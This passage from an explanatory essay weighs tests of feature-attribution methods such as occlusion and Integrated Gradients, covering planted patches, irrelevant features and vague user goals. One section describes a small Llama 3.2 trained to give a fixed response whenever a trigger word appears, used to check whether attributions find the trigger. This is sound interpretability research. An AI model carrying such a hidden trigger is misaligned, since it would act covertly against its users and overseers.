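Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, found a partial solution. They take a trained network and search for patches of pixels that affect it in a known way. To create a patch that should get no credit for class A, they start with an image of random noise and a patch that activates class A. They then adjust a second patch until it activates class B but leaves the score for class A unchanged, whether or not the first patch is present. The metric is the share of the attribution for class A that falls on the second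 patch.

This tests a network that someone might use, but the answers are known only for artificial patches on noise, not for ordinary photographs. They are also answers about contributions, because they concern the effect of adding a whole patch. Changing a single pixel in the second patch might still affect the score for class A, and an exact gradient could correctly reflect this.

In another test, Khakzar and colleagues use two patches that each fully activate a class, and adding both has no further effect. They expect an attribution to give the patches equal credit. The Shapley value would do this, but occlusion would give both zero, which correctly measures the effect of removing one patch.

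### Planted features that are too easy

A feature planted in the data is often much easier to find than the features a model normally uses. For their text test, Lee and colleagues trained a small version of Llama 3.2 to give one fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. In the model that did this most reliably, occlusion placed all of its attribution on the trigger word, while Integrated Gradients placed only 4% on it. This test is ideal for occlusion because deleting that single word stops the response. Occlusion might miss a trigger that appeared twice in the prompt.

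On a version of the model that followed the trigger less reliably, occlusion's share fell from 100% to 7.8%, though it still ranked first. Its perfect score on the first model is therefore weak evidence of how well it would find subtler influences. Researchers can make such tests more realistic by planting two redundant features, or features that matter only in combination.

Another easy test is to add irrelevant features and check that they get low scores. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), which introduces the FeatureSHAP method, notes that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient. An attribution could give every irrelevant feature zero and still divide the credit among the relevant ones incorrectly. In the same paper, 37 practitioners also judged six examples, including whether the attributions matched their own understanding. Their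 judgments are evidence about plausibility and perceived usefulness, but they don't show whether the relevant features got the right scores.

These weaknesses make a failure on a simple model more informative than a pass. If a metric gives the wrong answer a better score on a model with two features and a known formula, that failure needs a good explanation before anyone relies on the metric for a large network. A metric that passes has avoided only one mistake, and unfamiliar inputs or the shape of removed regions could still distort its results on real data.

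### Several goals and vague questions

A user may have several goals at once. The loan applicant may want to know both what accounts for her score and how to raise it. It is best to give her two attributions, each with its own label and test. If there is room for only one, she has to decide which question matters more. Weighting the goals would be defensible if the weights reflected how much harm each wrong answer would do, but that is rarely known.

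Many people also can't state their question precisely enough to say what units the answer should have. In *Position*'s survey of 34 respondents, 58.8% wanted explanations to enhance trust and the same share wanted to understand patterns in data, but neither goal has an obvious target quantity.

Researchers can help clarify a person's question by asking what they would do differently depending on the answer, or by showing them two answers to a simple example. Someone who looks at the loan score and says that "savings" doesn't answer their question probably wants to know what to change. If the question is still vague, researchers can test whether an explanation improves a particular decision, but they should not describe a good result as evidence that the attribution is correct.
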